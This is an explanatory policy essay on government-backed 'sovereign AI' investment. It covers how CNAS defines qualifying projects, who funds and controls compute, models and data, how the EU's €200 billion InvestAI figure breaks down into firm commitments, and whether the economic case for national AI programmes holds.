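# Sovereign AI investment and the fear of falling behind

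## What is a sovereign AI investment?

Sovereign AI is a government-backed effort to gain national control over some part of artificial intelligence, such as the computers that run it, the models, or the data behind them. The idea grew out of older claims of sovereignty over the internet. China set out a policy of "cyber sovereignty" in a 2010 white paper, and the European Union later made "digital sovereignty" a theme of its technology law. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues describe in *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (2026) how, with AI, the concern moved from content and data flows to dependence on the suppliers of its parts. The term "sovereign AI" spread after November 2023, when Jensen Huang, head of the American chip designer Nvidia, told a conference in Paris that every country needed to build its own. In *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues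 (2026) call Nvidia both a primary driver of the term and a primary beneficiary.

### A cloud in Abu Dhabi

In November 2025, the American software and cloud company Oracle announced a cluster of more than 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips in Abu Dhabi for building and running AI models (Oracle, 2025). The emirate's government sponsors the project and wants to automate all its processes by 2027. Nvidia reports that 25 public bodies there already use Oracle's systems, with services that include licence-renewal notices and assistants in over 15 languages. Core42, part of the Emirati AI group G42, supplies the underlying infrastructure. The consultancy Deloitte coordinates the work and says that sensitive government data does not leave the emirate.

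The Abu Dhabi cloud is sovereign in that the machines are on Emirati soil, the government decides what they are used for, and its files stay in the country. But the chips need American approval. Bloomberg's *Trump Team Approves Nvidia Chip Sales for US Projects in UAE* (2025) reported that the first export licences under a US–UAE agreement, worth several billion dollars, went to American customers, including Oracle. In July 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs American export controls, published a list of those in the United Arab Emirates who may receive advanced AI chips without a licence. According to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), UAE government agencies qualify, but state-owned corporations do not. Eight American companies also qualify, including Oracle. G42 and Core42 qualify until 6 April 2027, unless the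 Bureau gives further notice, and to keep their approval they must become US companies by then or apply again. The Emirati firm that the Abu Dhabi cloud is built on could therefore lose its approval in 2027, while the American firm that operates the cloud has approval with no end date.

### The AI stack

The AI stack is the set of layers that an AI service depends on. The bottom layer is electricity, and the next is chips. Most AI work runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), which suit AI because they carry out thousands of simple multiplications at once. American firms design most of the advanced GPUs, and factories in Taiwan and South Korea make them. Data centres house thousands of GPUs, wired together and cooled, and cloud companies rent out the capacity over a network. "Compute" usually means the processing power in these lower layers. Data and models come next, followed by the applications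 people use, such as a chatbot that answers questions about housing benefit.

Analysts divide the AI stack differently. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) starts with a common five-layer model (energy, chips, infrastructure, models and applications) and adds talent, capital, research, governance and security, which it says policymakers often neglect. Tanner and colleagues start further down, with minerals.

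The compute is used for training and inference. Training builds a model. A South Korean consortium led by the telecoms company SK Telecom built A.X K1, a language model with 519 billion parameters, the numbers inside a model that determine what it produces. The consortium trained it on about ten trillion tokens (words and pieces of words) over about 73 days, starting with 1,024 Nvidia GPUs and ending with 1,536. A single GPU would have needed between 75,000 and 112,000 days to do the same work. Inference is running the finished model to answer requests. Each answer takes a tiny fraction of the compute used in training, but the total grows with the number of users and continues for as long as the model is in use.

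A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Many government-backed models are far smaller, although size is only a crude guide to capability. CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) reports that about two-thirds of the government-backed models trained from scratch have fewer than 70 billion parameters, while Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion.

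Some developers keep their models' parameters private and sell access through an API, which lets customers send requests to the developer's servers. Others publish the parameters, so anyone with enough compute can download these open-weight models, run them, and adapt them through fine-tuning, a short round of extra training on local data.

### What counts as a sovereign project

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, keeps the fullest public list of sovereign AI projects. Its paper *The Rise of Sovereign AI* defines such a project as a government-backed initiative that is explicitly tied to national strategic interests and includes material public investment in domestic compute, models or data. By June 2026 CNAS had found 185 of these projects. About 59 percent concern infrastructure, 32 percent models and 9 percent data.

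CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026) sets working rules for what counts as a sovereign AI investment. A project needs a documented government act, such as a law, contract or grant agreement, and a real government contribution in money or in kind. A minister's endorsement is not enough. The project must also have a stated aim of national security, economic strength or the preservation of language and culture. Where the budget is public, the government must contribute at least $2 million for infrastructure or $250,000 for a model or dataset. Compute must be located inside the country, or inside the region for shared programmes, but a model project can use machines anywhere. The index covers projects from December 2022 onward, just after the release of ChatGPT, and excludes the United States and China.

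These rules do not require the state to own what it pays for. A foreign company may supply and operate the whole system, as long as a public body is a contracting party, investor or funder and the result is an AI facility inside the country. Abu Dhabi's cloud clearly meets these conditions. CNAS also leaves out regulation that comes without technology, so it would not count a government's spending on AI inspectors alone.

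CSET prefers the term "partial sovereignty". It argues that officials treat a country's AI stack as either closed and national or open and global, when real systems are mixtures. India funds its own language models and public computing but relies on American cloud companies and GPUs. Singapore backs SEA-LION, a family of open models for Southeast Asian languages, but has no cutting-edge AI chips of its own. CSET's approach is to ask how much control a state has over each layer and what it gave up to get that control. This is better than asking whether a project is sovereign, though CSET offers no way to measure the answer.

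Singh and Sengupta (2025), in *Sovereign AI*, do try to put numbers on it. The two researchers, who work at the consulting firm Accenture, divide sovereignty into four pillars: data, compute, models and norms. Each pillar gets a score between 0 and 1 that rises with spending, but more and more slowly. For data the score is D = 1 − e^(−a·x), where x is the money and a is how well the country turns money into capacity; compute (C) and norms work the same way. Overall sovereignty is a weighted sum of the four, with weights that reflect what the government cares about. Models get an extra term:

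M = 1 − e^(−a·x) + θ·D·C, up to a maximum of 1,

where θ says how strongly data and compute reinforce each other. Because the term multiplies the two scores, lopsided spending earns little from it. A country at 0.9 on compute and zero on data gets nothing, while one at 0.45 on each gets about 0.2θ. The advice that follows is to spread the budget until the last dollar adds equally to sovereignty in every pillar.

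The model's weak point is how it handles dependence. Its planner chooses openness to foreign partners separately from spending, and only openness carries risk. In Abu Dhabi, a single contract raised both the emirate's compute and its exposure to an American supplier.

The fourth pillar, norms, is also ambiguous. Singh and Sengupta use the term for local languages, values and cultural priorities in AI systems. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) borrows their scheme but uses the term for regulatory standards and safety protocols, so a state could do a great deal under one definition and nothing under the other.

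### Where the machine stands and who controls it

Data localisation is a legal requirement to store data inside the country. It is a form of border control and creates no AI capability. Singh and Sengupta point out that a foreign company may still manage and access the data. They use "data sovereignty" only for full legal and infrastructural control over the data and the systems that hold it.

Hosting a cloud inside the country keeps the processing at home too, but the operator's own government still has some legal power over the data. *Whose Law Governs Canadian Data?* explains that the CLOUD Act, a US law, lets American law enforcement require American providers to disclose data they control, even when it is stored abroad. In June 2025 a French Senate inquiry asked Microsoft France's legal director, under oath, to guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to US authorities without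 French agreement. He could not, PPC Land reported. Cloud companies have responded with products that reduce this exposure. Meinhardt and colleagues describe a Microsoft service in which customers keep the encryption keys outside Microsoft's cloud, so that Microsoft cannot read what it stores, and arrangements in which a local company runs the cloud instead of the American one. In Abu Dhabi, the Act's reach would depend on how much of the data Oracle controls, rather than Core42 or the government.

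*AI Compute Sovereignty*, a paper by researchers at Oxford and Aalto universities, offers a cleaner test based on how much AI compute is on a country's territory, the nationality of the companies that own the data centres, and the nationality of the chip vendors. Abu Dhabi does well on territory. Ownership is mixed, with an Emirati government body and an Emirati infrastructure firm alongside an American operator, and the chips are American.

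Governments can use "sovereignty" to mean nearly opposite things. Huynh (2026), in *Which 'AI Sovereignty' Are You Buying?*, contrasts the European Union, which has proposed keeping foreign cloud providers away from sensitive work, with Malaysia, which hosts both Amazon and Alibaba data centres so that it can always switch between them.

### Control over training, control over inference

A state can control how an AI model is trained, how it is run, or both. Whoever trains the model chooses the languages and sources that go into it and the requests it should refuse. The operator decides who may use it, sees their questions, and can switch it off.

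Most national model projects that disclose their starting point fine-tune a foreign open-weight model. The government then fully controls inference, if it has the machines, but someone else has done most of the training. CNAS finds that this satisfies most countries, which want to run, modify and govern a model at home without relying on a foreign firm's API or licence. Others train from scratch and accept a weaker model, as Switzerland did with Apertus, which the canton of Ticino has since adapted to translate confidential documents. Singh and Sengupta warn that updates, user feedback and links to outside services may later bring foreign dependence back into a model that began as a national one, so somebody has to keep auditing it.

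Even a state with a fully equipped data centre does not have sole control over who uses it. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) set new limits on chip exports to overseas data centres that rent out large amounts of compute to companies based in China and certain other countries. A host government that wants American chips therefore has to consider how the United States views its data centres' customers.

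### How the state pays, and what it gets

Governments use at least seven instruments, often several at once.

| Instrument | What the state owns | What the state can decide |
|---|---|---|
| Direct purchase of chips or a supercomputer | The machines | Who uses them and for what, within export conditions |
| Compute vouchers (credits for computing time) | Nothing lasting | Which firms and researchers qualify |
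| Grants to model builders | Usually nothing | Terms of release, languages, milestones |
| Equity stake | Shares | Company policy, in proportion to its votes |
| Loan guarantee (a promise to repay the lender if the borrower fails) | Nothing, but it carries the risk | Conditions of the loan |
| Tax and planning concessions | Nothing, unless it keeps the land | Site, power supply, conditions of the permit |
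| Procurement preference | A service, for the length of the contract | Which suppliers may bid |

France's Adastra2 is a straightforward purchase. GENCI, the national body for high-performance computing, owns the machine, a public computing centre in Montpellier hosts it, and researchers apply for time through a national scheme. It cost €25 million and runs on 112 processors from the American company AMD. For the A.X K1 model, the Korean government gave grants and SK Telecom bought the GPUs itself. The consortium then released the model under a licence that lets anyone use, change and sell it. The state therefore owns neither the GPUs nor any exclusive right to the model, and it exerted its influence through the terms it set before paying the grants.

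Vouchers leave a country with even less, because the machines still belong to the vendor when the credits run out. CNAS nevertheless counts programmes that subsidise computing time for domestic users, even where a vendor operates the hardware. Its list of qualifying contributions omits loan guarantees, so it might not count a data centre that a state supported only in that way. Procurement preference needs no separate budget line, although the state may pay more for what it buys. In November 2025 the French president, Emmanuel Macron, called for a European preference in public purchasing and for sovereignty criteria in choosing the sites of large EU-backed AI data centres.

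Budgets can mislead readers about which instrument a government is using. CNAS lists the Abu Dhabi cluster at $3.54 billion, the dollar value of 13 billion dirhams. *Abu Dhabi to be the world's first fully AI-native government*, from Abu Dhabi's Department of Government Enablement, gives 13 billion dirhams as the cost of the emirate's whole digital strategy for 2025 to 2027. That strategy includes staff software and training for citizens, so the chips can account for only part of the cost.

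### Who holds the compute

This spending starts from a very uneven base. CSET puts the United States at 75 percent of the world's AI compute and China at 15 percent. CNAS gives 90 percent for the two together, citing a June 2025 estimate by Konstantin Pilz and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends. That estimate is now a year and a half old and predates half of the projects on the CNAS list. It also counts clusters by location, so an American company's data centre in the Gulf would count toward the Gulf's share.

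The Oxford and Aalto researchers instead counted the sites of nine large public cloud providers. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that they found 225 cloud regions, of which 132, in 33 countries, had AI chips, and that 24 of those countries had infrastructure fit for training. *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026) repeats the terms that have come from such counts: a "Compute North" that can develop AI, a "Compute South" that mostly runs it, and a "Compute Desert" with no meaningful capacity. Because the count covers only public clouds, it would leave out a state-owned machine like Adastra2.

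## How much have countries committed, and to what?

Sovereign AI spending is nearly as concentrated as compute ownership. In the August 2026 edition of its index, CNAS finds that the ten largest spenders account for roughly 90 percent of all disclosed investment. The United Arab Emirates and Japan alone account for nearly two-thirds. Outside the top ten, a country's disclosed total rarely exceeds a few hundred million dollars.

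The number of projects gives a much flatter picture. The index had one project in January 2023. In its August commentary, CNAS counted 184, in 67 countries and the European Union (the index page gives 185). Half of these date from the twelve months to June 2026. Governments launched 51 in the second half of 2025 and 41 in the first half of 2026, which is more than in all of 2024.

Forty percent of these countries back only one project. The ten countries that entered the index for the first time in 2026, including Ghana, Egypt, Nepal and Paraguay, are all lower- or middle-income. But most new projects come from countries that already had one. India has the most projects, with 11, after adding four infrastructure programmes in the first half of the year.

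Infrastructure, such as data centres and chips, made up 80 percent of the sovereign AI projects launched in the first half of 2026, up from 62 percent in the previous six months, while data projects made up 5 percent. CNAS gives only four examples of places with working programmes for all three of compute, models and data: India, South Korea, the United Kingdom and Taiwan.

Ghana and South Africa launched the first compute projects that CNAS has recorded in sub-Saharan Africa, and the South African one shows how small such projects can be. The University of Cape Town is setting up shared GPU servers for African researchers with a grant of 71 million rand (about $4.2 million) from Britain's foreign ministry and a Canadian public research funder. On paper, Abu Dhabi's cloud is more than 800 times as large. The university hopes to serve about 100 users in the first year and 300 by the third.

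The shares of money are less reliable than the project counts. They cover only what governments disclose, and the index has no budget for Poland's Helios supercomputer or the Korean grants behind A.X K1, so neither adds to its country's total. A listed budget may also cover more than the project. For Abu Dhabi's cloud, CNAS uses a digital-strategy figure that probably inflates the UAE's share by an unknown amount. For Cape Town, however, CNAS left out the £58 million aid partnership that the grant belongs to. CNAS warns that its totals mix announced plans, signed contracts, approved budgets and money already spent.

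### How to read an announcement

Public money usually goes through several stages. A minister announces a figure, then a parliament or cabinet appropriates some or all of it, which gives a ministry legal permission to spend. The ministry signs contracts and pays as the work gets done. This can take years, and the sum can shrink at any stage.

A project's stage does not show how much of its budget has been spent. In its methodology, CNAS calls a project "announced" once a government has made a formal commitment, such as a law or a memorandum, but has not yet opened a tender. The next stages are "in procurement" and "in development". A project is "operational" once its services are at least partly available, so even then a government may still have most of the budget to spend. CNAS adds that announced projects may face long delays or never appear.

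A government that promises to "mobilise" a sum is usually counting both its own money and the private investment it hopes to attract. Companies would have made some of that investment anyway. Economists call the part that would not have happened without public support "additionality", and announcements rarely separate it out.

Governments also announce the same money more than once. *From Frameworks to Factories* (Warso and Keseru, 2026), a study of EU AI funding for the European digital-policy think tank Open Future, gives an EU example. A 2018 plan promised at least €1 billion a year for AI from two EU programmes, Horizon Europe and Digital Europe. Years later, the Commission presented the same figure, from the same programmes, as a new milestone of its Apply AI Strategy.

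### The main national programmes

The sums below are those that governments and state companies gave at launch, so later budgets may have changed them.

| Country | Headline sum | What the sum covers |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 13 billion dirhams ($3.54 billion), 2025–2027 | Abu Dhabi's whole digital strategy, including a cloud already in use |
| Saudi Arabia | Up to $10 billion over five years, May 2025 | A joint plan by the state-owned company HUMAIN and the American chip designer AMD |
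| Japan | ¥10 trillion by fiscal 2030, November 2024 | Public support for chips and AI together |
| South Korea | ₩10.1 trillion for 2026, August 2025 | The government's budget proposal for AI, for one year |
| European Union | €200 billion, February 2025 | A target, three-quarters of it private money |
| France | €109 billion, February 2025 | Almost entirely private and foreign pledges |
| United Kingdom | £2 billion, June 2025 | Public money from a multi-year spending review |
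| Canada | C$2 billion, April 2024 | Public money over five years |
| India | ₹103.7 billion (about $1.25 billion), March 2024 | Public money over five years, with cabinet approval |
| South Africa | 71 million rand ($4.2 million) | A grant from British and Canadian public bodies |

France's headline commitment of €109 billion is larger than Japan's, but most of the money does not come from the French state. President Macron announced the sum on the eve of the Paris AI summit, and its largest part was an Emirati offer of €30 billion to €50 billion for a data-centre campus in France. The Canadian investment firm Brookfield offered another €20 billion. Because the French total includes Emirati money, anyone adding up national headline figures could easily count that money twice.

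Japan's ¥10 trillion, about $65 billion at the time, is public support for both semiconductors and AI, and it includes subsidies, investments and loan guarantees. The government hoped it would lead to more than ¥50 trillion of public and private investment over ten years. South Korea's figure is more definite because it is the amount the government asked the National Assembly to approve for 2026, about three times what it had set aside for 2025. It is smaller than Japan's partly because it covers a single year.

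The Saudi figure relates to HUMAIN rather than to the state budget. The Public Investment Fund, the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, owns HUMAIN and launched it in May 2025 to build data centres and models. HUMAIN's agreement with AMD covers 500 megawatts of computing capacity. Under a separate agreement with Nvidia, it expected to receive several hundred thousand chips over five years, beginning with 18,000. CNAS counts investment by a sovereign wealth fund as a government contribution, so it would treat HUMAIN's own spending as public. The UAE has a similar arrangement for its largest project, a planned five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. G42 is building the first gigawatt for OpenAI and other American partners, and scheduled the first 200 megawatts for 2026.

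The United Kingdom, Canada and India promised less, but most of it was money their governments control. Britain's £2 billion was to carry out its AI action plan, including up to £500 million for a Sovereign AI Unit to back British AI companies. Canada divided its C$2 billion into up to C$1 billion for public supercomputing, up to C$700 million to support commercial data centres, and up to C$300 million to help smaller firms pay for computing time. India put about 44 percent of its AI mission's budget into compute, mainly by subsidising time on GPUs that private companies own.

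In Europe, national and EU money also overlap. Spain's 1HealthAI, a planned supercomputing centre for health research in Galicia, has a budget of $97.1 million from the Spanish science ministry, the Galician government and the EU's supercomputing body. CNAS lists such a site as a national entry and shared European programmes separately, so adding the two together could count the same money twice.

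### Taking apart the €200 billion

The EU's InvestAI initiative has one of the largest headline figures of any sovereign AI programme, and enough documents exist to trace it from the announcement to the machines. In Paris on 11 February 2025, European Commission President von der Leyen welcomed a pledge of €150 billion from "providers, investors and industry" and said that the EU could "top up" by €50 billion (*Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*).

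The EU therefore never controlled three-quarters of the total. The €150 billion pledge came from the EU AI Champions Initiative, a group of companies that included Airbus, Volkswagen and the French model developer Mistral AI. According to Fortune (2025), international investors had "earmarked" the money for AI-related opportunities in Europe over five years. By May 2026 the group had more than 110 members, but Warso and Keseru found that neither the companies nor the Commission had published any details of how they would distribute the money.

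Along with the pledge, the companies urged the EU in their letter to postpone obligations under the AI Act, its main law on AI, for two years. Warso and Keseru take this to mean that the investment depends on lighter regulation. It is harder to know whether investors would have stayed away from profitable projects without a delay.

The public €50 billion was not all new money either. The European Commission's *EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment* (2025) listed three existing programmes, Digital Europe, Horizon Europe and InvestEU, as the source of the initial funding. Member states could add money from their regional-development allocations. InvestEU mostly provides guarantees, which let banks lend more than they otherwise would, so it can support a large sum with little public spending.

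The EU's €200 billion equals ten years of its 2018 target, which was €20 billion a year for the decade after 2020. Warso and Keseru call it a tenfold increase, but that compares the new total with a single year of the old target. If the whole sum runs over five years, as the private pledge does, it comes to €40 billion a year, twice the old rate.

EU law commits much less. In January 2026 the Council of the EU gave the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, the partnership that buys Europe's public supercomputers, the task of setting up "AI gigafactories", data centres large enough to train frontier models. The regulation caps the EU's contribution at €4.12 billion. Warso and Keseru count this as the legally committed part of the €200 billion, or about 2 percent. As they also point out, the cap covers everything EuroHPC does, so even 2 percent is an overestimate. EuroHPC's 2021 regulation already allowed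 it up to €3.08 billion, so the cap has risen by only about €1 billion.

That is also roughly the amount of firm EU money behind the gigafactories. On 30 July 2026 EuroHPC opened a tender for up to seven of them, with a headline figure of €30 billion. The Digital Skills and Jobs Platform (2026), an EU website, sets out the most that the EU will pay for each project:

| Size of project | Number | EU money, first phase | EU money, second phase |
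|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | Up to 4 | €100 million each | €400 million each |
| Large | Up to 3 | €200 million each | €800 million each |
| All projects | Up to 7 | €1 billion | €4 billion |

Member states are to match the EU's €5 billion, bringing public money to €10 billion. The Commission hopes to attract the remaining €20 billion from private investors. The EU's share of the €30 billion is just under 17 percent, the most it can pay towards a gigafactory's capital cost under the regulation.

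Most of the EU's €5 billion is due to come from its next long-term budget, which starts in 2028, according to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026). Member states have yet to agree on that budget, so Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) counts only the first-phase €1 billion as a firm EU commitment, or half a percent of the original €200 billion.

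The member states' matching €5 billion is also uncertain, because a state's pledge lapses if no gigafactory on its territory is selected, according to EuroHPC JU's published answers to bidders. The state may then support a project elsewhere, but it does not have to. Eighteen member states have signed the agreement to buy jointly. In November EuroHPC JU moved the deadline for the medium-sized projects to 4 February 2027 so that governments could finish their budget procedures (*Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia*, 2026). Bidding for the large projects closed on 3 December 2026.

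The public money will buy computing time, and the winning consortia will own the machines. Because a guaranteed customer makes it easier for them to borrow, the Commission expects two private euros for every public one. This is much more modest than the February 2025 plan for a €20 billion fund that would hold shares in the projects and use EU money to reduce other investors' risk. Warso and Keseru report that by April 2026 the fund's structure was still unsettled and it had raised no private capital.

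The number of gigafactories has meanwhile risen from four to seven. Open Future gives minimums of 75,000 advanced chips for each medium site and 100,000 for each large one. If all seven reach full size, they would hold at least 600,000 chips, about 24 times as many as Europe's most powerful AI factory has now.

None of Europe's planned AI gigafactories is running. EuroHPC expects to choose the winners in 2027 and the first machines to be working within 18 months of that. Earlier money funded what Europe has in operation. EuroHPC has deployed 12 supercomputers and supports 19 smaller "AI factories", which combine a supercomputer with help for start-ups and researchers. When the Commission launched InvestAI, it described the €10 billion behind the AI factories as existing support. Warso and Keseru call all 19 operational, which seems too generous, because in July 2026 EuroHPC said it was still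 overseeing their implementation, and Spain's 1HealthAI, one of the 19, is waiting for its supercomputer.

Separating these layers for one programme took several documents, and nobody can do it for the EU's AI spending as a whole, because the EU does not label that spending consistently. The European Court of Auditors recommended a common label in 2024. The Commission refused, citing the cost and the burden, and the member states backed the Commission. Money that passes through the European Investment Bank is even harder to follow, because the bank names the commercial banks it lends through but not the companies that receive the loans.

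### Beside the largest cloud companies

Fortune reported in October 2026 that Amazon planned about $220 billion in capital spending for the year, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. The total is about $740 billion, or $2 billion a day.

At that rate, it takes the four companies less than six days to spend the equivalent of the full €10 billion of public gigafactory money ($11.4 billion, as converted by McNeil (2026) in *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories*). The €1 billion that is firm equals about half a day of their spending, and the budget for Abu Dhabi's three-year digital strategy equals less than two days. The EU would also spread its money over several years, so the annual gap is wider than these figures suggest.

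This comparison has limits. The companies' plans include warehouses, offices and ordinary cloud services as well as AI, and the companies build many of their data centres in the countries that now want sovereign capacity. Some of the much smaller programmes were never meant to compete with them. Researchers in Cape Town can do useful work with a few GPU servers, and a ministry can run an open-weight model on its own documents with far fewer than 100,000 chips. The gap matters most for governments that say they want to train frontier models, as the Commission does.

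Government officials tend to compare their own efforts with Stargate and China, although neither resembles what most states are doing. Stargate is a private venture, despite its launch at the White House in January 2025. OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and MGX, an Abu Dhabi state-backed investment firm, said they would invest up to $500 billion in American data centres over four years, with $100 billion to start immediately. The federal government did not invest a comparable sum. If the partners spend the full $500 billion, they will average $125 billion a year, about a sixth of what the four large cloud companies plan to spend in 2026.

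China is spending state money on a large scale to develop its own chip supply, which few other governments attempt. American export controls keep the most advanced chips out of the country. In 2024 its finance ministry and large state banks put 344 billion yuan, about $47 billion, into the third phase of a national semiconductor fund. A separate AI fund of 60 billion yuan followed in January 2025. Most governments in the CNAS index still buy their chips from American companies, and Nvidia alone supplies GPUs to 45 percent of the infrastructure projects. The index excludes the United States and China, so its spending shares cover only the rest of the world.

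## What reasons do governments give, and does the economic case hold?

Governments justify this spending on grounds of security, the economy, culture and autonomy, according to CNAS. Most strategies combine several of these reasons, so a minister who loses the argument on one can move to another. But each reason supports a different kind of purchase, and the prices differ widely.

### The four stated reasons

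Britain's technology secretary, Liz Kendall, made the security case to a London defence think tank in April 2026, saying that "AI is now the engine of economic power and hard power" (Kendall 2026, *Rebuilding Britain for the new world*). Security justifies public money only if a state has work it cannot safely give to a foreign supplier and the domestic system does that work well enough. Tanner and colleagues give the example of analysing military data on a foreign company's cloud, which could leak intelligence or let another state interfere. They also warn that national systems may be less secure and less reliable than foreign ones. A defence ministry can do much of this sensitive work in a modest, well-guarded data centre with models it runs itself.

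Kendall's comparison of AI with navies and railways implies something much larger. A small navy loses to a big one, so if the comparison is right, only frontier capability is enough. Few governments act as if they believe this. Chatham House, a London think tank, compared national strategies and found that only the United States and China seek to dominate the most advanced AI.

The Press Information Bureau's *Sarvam AI Powering a Made-in-India AI Revolution* (2026), a government briefing on an Indian model developer, makes the case on language, calling for models "trained on Indian languages, local data, and real-world contexts". This justifies the spending only if foreign models serve those languages badly and will continue to, and if a national model would close the gap more cheaply than alternatives such as publishing good Indian-language data for every developer to use. Cultural arguments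 can also be political. Tanner and colleagues report that Taiwan built its TAIDE model partly as a counterweight to Chinese models, which must follow "core socialist" values. Chatham House adds that authoritarian governments want control over what foreign models tell their citizens.

Some governments say they want autonomy. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said "We will be masters in our own house" in *Prime Minister Carney launches Canada's new national artificial intelligence strategy*. Chatham House reports that South Korea's lead AI strategist wants freedom from the "neo-imperialism" of the American and Chinese technology race. Autonomy justifies an investment only if there is a real risk that a supplier will cut off access or abuse its position, and the investment lowers that risk. CNAS doubts that data centres lower it, given how many run on American chips. *Japan's Second Artificial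 Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026) sets out to "avoid excessive dependence on any particular country or company". It also aims for "strategic indispensability", meaning that other countries should need Japanese chip materials and equipment, which is leverage a country can gain without owning a language model.

Governments are most likely to attach a number to the economic reason. Canada's new strategy, AI for All, "targets an additional $200 billion of economic growth" and 250,000 new AI-related jobs over five years, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Prime Minister Carney launches AI for All* (2026). The economic case justifies the spending only if the programme raises national income by more than the same money would have elsewhere, and if private firms were unlikely to do the work themselves.

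The Canadian figures are hard to test because neither the announcement nor Carney's speech specifies whether the C$200 billion is an annual gain or a total over five years. Canada's economy produces a little over C$3 trillion a year, so an annual gain of that size would be about 6 percent of output, while a five-year total would be little more than 1 percent a year. The jobs target would more than double the 150,000 jobs that Carney counts as directly related to AI, but many of the people who filled the new jobs would leave other jobs to take them.

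A ministry can get a secure system or a good Marathi chatbot for a fairly small sum. Economic growth as a goal sets no such limit on spending, so governments have to rely on it to justify their largest programmes.

### Where markets might fall short

Economists usually recommend a subsidy only when a market failure causes private firms to invest too little. Governments justify sovereign AI programmes mainly by citing three such failures.

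Researchers and small firms often cannot afford the compute they need. High prices alone are not a market failure, but a university that discovers something usually cannot charge everyone who benefits, so it will buy less compute than would be good for the country. Sellers may also overcharge. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) finds that the high cost of training general-purpose models creates large economies of scale, which favour a few big developers. More recent evidence is less gloomy, as the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence Markets* (2026) still finds significant risks to competition but also reports falling prices for language models and some real rivalry from specialised firms.

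This argument supports subsidised access, such as the extra C$700 million that Carney promised for a fund to help smaller Canadian firms obtain compute. It does not support state ownership of the machines. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) also warns that the public may get too little back if public compute only lowers the costs of private research and the companies keep all the patents. The paper proposes sending a share of licensing royalties back to the public computing centre.

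Companies also underinvest in skills. An engineer who learns to train a large model can take that knowledge to a competitor, so the employer who paid for the learning captures only part of its value. A subsidy can correct this if the engineers stay in the country and the project teaches them scarce skills. Training a model from scratch probably does teach such skills. Most of the new projects are infrastructure, however, and renting out imported GPUs in a data center run by a foreign company probably teaches much less.

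The oldest argument is the one for infant industries. A new industry may have high costs only because it is new. If costs fall with experience, temporary support could carry it to the point where it competes unaided. In the nineteenth century John Stuart Mill added the condition that the industry must eventually manage without help, and Charles Bastable added that the later gains must repay the cost of the support. Bastable's condition is easy to write down. Suppose that a government spends S a year for T years and afterwards the country gains B a year for ever, compared with buying the product abroad. With a yearly discount rate r, the support pays only if

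B > S × ((1 + r)^T − 1).

At a discount rate of 5 percent, ten years of support at €1 billion a year must produce a permanent gain of about €0.63 billion a year to break even. Twenty years of support must produce €1.65 billion a year. The formula also favours support, because it assumes that the gains last forever, but a language model can be out of date within a year.

Scale both strengthens and weakens the infant-industry argument in AI. If Korinek and Vipra are right, a newcomer that grows large enough could earn a great deal, but one in a country of ten million people may never reach that size. The United States and China attract about 65 percent of global AI investment, according to a World Economic Forum and Bain paper described in Computer Weekly's *Davos 2026* (2026). Private investors are also already funding the industry, so a government that says its national developer needs public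 money because investors are too cautious has to explain why they are cautious about that firm in particular.

Many officials have a simpler fear, that their country will have to keep paying foreign suppliers for AI indefinitely. Daws (2026) reports in *Council for Science and Technology urges UK AI sovereignty plan* that British government advisers warned in October of a future as a "high-value AI customer". *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* (Athey and Scott Morton, 2025) gives this concern theoretical support. It models an economy that imports AI and pays one fee for access and another for each use. Firms that adopt AI cut their costs and displace some workers, while the fees leave the country. If the supplier has market power, the displaced workers can lose both from lower wages and from the supplier raising its prices. If only one fee is capped, the supplier takes the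 profit through the other.

Their model supports regulating fees and helping displaced workers into other jobs, which would cost much less than a national AI industry. But the paper is theoretical, and a small country may struggle to regulate an American company's prices. Open-weight models also limit prices, because a customer who can run a good free model will not pay much more for a slightly better one. A domestic developer would push prices down further only if its model were good enough for customers to switch.

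### Using AI and making it

An economy can gain from AI by using it or by selling it, and most of the evidence for large gains concerns use. In the best-known workplace study, Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed about 5,000 customer-support agents as their employer introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies. The agents resolved about 15 percent more problems an hour, and the least experienced improved much more. Most of the agents worked in the Philippines, and their output rose although the assistant ran on an American model and no part of the system was built in their country.

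Gains in one workplace do not automatically spread to a whole economy. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations to payroll records. Users reported saving about 3 percent of their working time, but the researchers found almost no effect on earnings or hours by the end of 2024. Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would raise American productivity by no more than about 0.7 percent over ten years. All of this work covers tools from before 2025, which were far weaker than today's agents, so it probably understates what AI can do now. But better tools would make adoption more valuable no matter where they were developed.

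Canada's own figures also suggest that most of the room for growth is in businesses using AI. Only about 12 percent of its businesses do so now, and the strategy aims for 60 percent by 2034. Carney did not say how much of the C$200 billion would come from businesses that use AI and how much from firms that sell it. Japan puts deployment before development. Its government concedes in its plan that the gaps with other growing countries in AI use and private investment widened in 2025. The plan begins with 180,000 civil servants using a government AI service that can switch between models. CSET argues that, for countries behind the frontier, adopting AI quickly can matter more than sovereignty.

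A decent reply is that a country may need people who understand how AI is built to use it well, and that some valuable uses depend on knowledge foreign developers lack. Japan's plan relies on this argument when it proposes specialised systems for its factories and care homes, built from the experience of people who work there. I think the argument is stronger for adapting models than for training a frontier model.

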